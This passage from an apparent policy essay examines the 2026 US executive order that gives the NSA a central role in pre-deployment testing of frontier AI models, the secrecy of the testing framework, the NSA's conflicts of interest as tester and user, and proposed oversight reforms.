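Developers can refuse to hand over a model, but they cannot refuse the classification. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who objected that NSA would decide the classification by a test that developers could neither see nor contest. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate" and creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

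An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, said that the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases. It also leaves the testers with a third of the time. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three possible gaps: a review too short to find the risks, developers who decline to take part, and criteria that cover too few models.

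Another gap was deliberate. In August the White House told major developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The government cannot recall these models after release, so testing them beforehand would arguably be more valuable than testing any others.

The programme may also be less voluntary than it looks. TechTarget doubts that a company bidding for government contracts would feel free to refuse. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described technology companies pitching ideas for secret safety measures to keep receiving federal contracts. Even without a licensing law, the government had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

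### The Commerce Department's testing centre

When Trump signed the order, the government already had a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of NIST, which scored the speech and face recognition tests. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024, and other companies have joined since. CAISI has completed more than 40 pre-deployment evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

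Companies take part by agreement, so the centre sees what they agree to show it. The Congressional Research Service points out that the early agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests. The centre nevertheless published some of its work, including evaluations that described serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, responded in the U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026) to reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. He asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing as far as possible, because outside researchers and companies build on open results. He did not object to the NSA's involvement and praised the agency's "world-class cybersecurity expertise".

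The order gives the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, only a consulting role, while NSA's director makes the central decision. This moves influence from NIST, which has long published test results, to NSA, which works mostly in secret.

### "Access to all the models"

On 27 August 2026, NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use it. He said NSA had used AI for decades but that the newest systems could do far more, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

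Kosiba did not say what he meant by "access." NSA's analysts could use a model through the company's own service, as any customer might. The agency could install a copy on government computers, as the Pentagon did with Claude. Or its testers could receive an unreleased model to find out what it can do. Kosiba also did not say which companies were involved, which models NSA already used, or whether anyone had given it an unreleased one.

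The NSA is apparently using at least one model, Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency has been experimenting with versions of it. Officials said the NSA was testing the defences of US military networks and Mythos's ability to find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. At the time, Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting in court over the supply chain label.

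Three days after the testing order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the same agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The NSA must therefore both judge how dangerous the models are and help give its colleagues access to them.

### What the government has kept back

The agencies finished the testing framework by the order's 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

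*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large developers had been able to read the framework, while most open-source developers had not. A company that knows the rules can plan a release around them. A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). By mid-September the government had given the group 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) said they revealed the AI evaluation framework only "very partly". In early November the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information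 on AI Testing Framework*.

The executive order makes the government's access to a model subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, use and disclosure. One would expect to find those requirements in the framework, but because its text is missing, nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether it lets NSA's testers pass an unreleased model, or the software flaws it finds, to the agency's own hackers.

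The extent of the NSA's informal influence is just as hard to establish. In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He also wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He named no sources for this, so it is weaker evidence than the order or the court filings. If his account is accurate, the order's ban on licensing has little practical effect.

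In VandeHei's main example, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told NSA and the Commerce Department's centre that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether every company paused.

*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported the agency's denial two days later. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that NSA did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography. An agency could truthfully deny slowing AI in general and still have asked for a pause in one line of research. Such a request would change what researchers work on without involving a grant, a contract or a test.

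### One agency as tester, user and keeper of secrets

An agency that wants to use a model has reasons to bias a test of it. It might be lenient to avoid delaying a tool that its analysts are waiting for. Or it might exaggerate the danger so that the model is released only to the government and a few partners, which would give the NSA an ability that its targets lack.

Software flaws create a separate problem because NSA both protects the government's networks and breaks into foreign ones, which often run the same software. If a model finds a flaw in a widely used program during a test, the agency can tell the maker, who will fix it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it against a foreign government. Until someone fixes the flaw, hospitals and banks that run the program are exposed too. The June order also gives NSA a role in setting up a clearinghouse that decides which flaws companies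 should repair first.

There is no public evidence that NSA has skewed a test or withheld a flaw found under this programme. In the encryption case it seems to have done the opposite, warning the public to move to newer standards sooner than even the companies had expected. But a conflict of interest calls for checks even if no one has yet acted on it, and the public could not easily find out if someone had, because the tests, results and rules are all secret.

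Defenders of the arrangement say no one else can do the job. To judge whether a model makes a dangerous new attack possible, a tester has to know which attacks are already possible, including secret ones. VandeHei called the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis. Publishing the benchmark would also help developers train their models to pass it and could show attackers what to look for.

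This is a good argument for involving NSA, but a less convincing one for letting its director decide or for keeping the results secret. The Commerce Department's centre has carried out more than 40 evaluations, so some of the necessary skill exists outside NSA, although that count doesn't measure how deep the evaluations went. NIST's face recognition tests also show that a tester can hide the questions and still publish the scores, including some that are awkward for agencies using the technology.

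Kosiba offered a different safeguard, saying that AI's use at NSA would always require a human to "double-, triple-check" that it complied with the law. That could prevent many mistakes, but the check would not be independent, because the human would work for NSA.

### Exemptions in Britain

Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) concludes that Britain's intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data. Likely uses include analysing sentiment, mapping people's relationships, predicting their movements and identifying targets. The campaign group objects that even when the government regulates AI, it exempts the agencies from many of the rules, so they work "with few guardrails or consequences".

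Privacy International based this account on leaks, procurement notices and official statements. Its findings about what the agencies do are therefore inferences, which it signals with words like "appear" and "likely". The point about exemptions is firmer because it concerns what public rules cover.

Even an inspector with a secure budget and protection from dismissal can't enforce a rule against an agency that the rule exempts. American rules also contain such gaps. The order that required civilian agencies to list their uses of AI exempted national security systems.

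British agencies need approval from both a minister and a judge for interception warrants. This is a substantial check on what they collect, but less of a check on what their software later infers from material they already hold, where AI makes the most difference.

The British state also has a financial interest in the technology. Its National Security Strategic Investment Fund backs start-ups, much as the CIA's In-Q-Tel does, and in July 2025 the government gave it another £330 million over four years. That is more than the ceiling on any of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with frontier AI companies.

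### Remedies

The privacy research under TIA shows why a separate budget matters. Its money came from the programme it was meant to restrain, and ended when the programme did. Model testing has a related weakness, because the June order relies on money that agencies already have, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the order leaves the resources for the benchmark unclear. A testing body with its own budget would not have to compete for funds with the agency's purchases. But a separate budget is not enough on its own, since the privacy board lost its quorum even though Congress funds it separately from the agencies it watches.

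Congress could protect an evaluator from dismissal by placing it outside the executive branch. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so a president cannot dismiss its head at will. But GAO has lacked access to the agencies. The CIA and NSA did not answer its 2004 survey of data mining, and GAO could not make them reply. The inspector general at the Department of Homeland Security, who worked inside the department, could send staff to examine ADVISE directly.

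Outside evaluators of AI models would need a law to free them from depending on companies' consent, which a company can now withdraw when a test is going badly. One bill before Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would make evaluation before deployment compulsory for certain models. A draft bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) has a section on testing frontier models before public release, and its definitions cover attacks that weaken a model's safety or alignment mechanisms. Some evaluators would also need security clearances to judge the classified part of the work.

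Wider access increases the risk of theft, because every organisation that holds an unreleased model, or a list of what the model can break, is another target. The Congressional Research Service raises this risk about the government's own systems. The risk is a reason to guarantee access to a few well-protected evaluators, rather than to many or to NSA alone.

A duty to publish would be the easiest of these reforms to introduce, because it needs no new institution. For each model, the government could state who tested it, for how long, with what overall result, whether officials asked for a delay, and whether the testing agency also uses the model. None of this would reveal the test questions. Experience with the data-mining reports suggests that the duty needs a broad definition and a fixed deadline after each release. Some results would have to stay secret until software makers had repaired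 the flaws, but the government could publish them afterward.

None of these measures would give the evaluator power to stop a release. That power would strengthen oversight only if the evaluator had no use of its own for the model. Giving it to NSA would worsen the conflict of interest, because the agency could keep a capability from others while using it.

Disclosing contracts would let outsiders see whether a company also supplies the agency reviewing it. Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon came out because the two went to court, and its competitors' terms are only partly public. Agencies could reasonably withhold where a model runs and which operations it supports, but it is harder to justify keeping secret the contract's value, the permitted uses and any limits on domestic surveillance. Requests to pause a line of research involve no contract, so Congress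 would have to address them separately, for example by requiring agencies to report each one to its intelligence committees.
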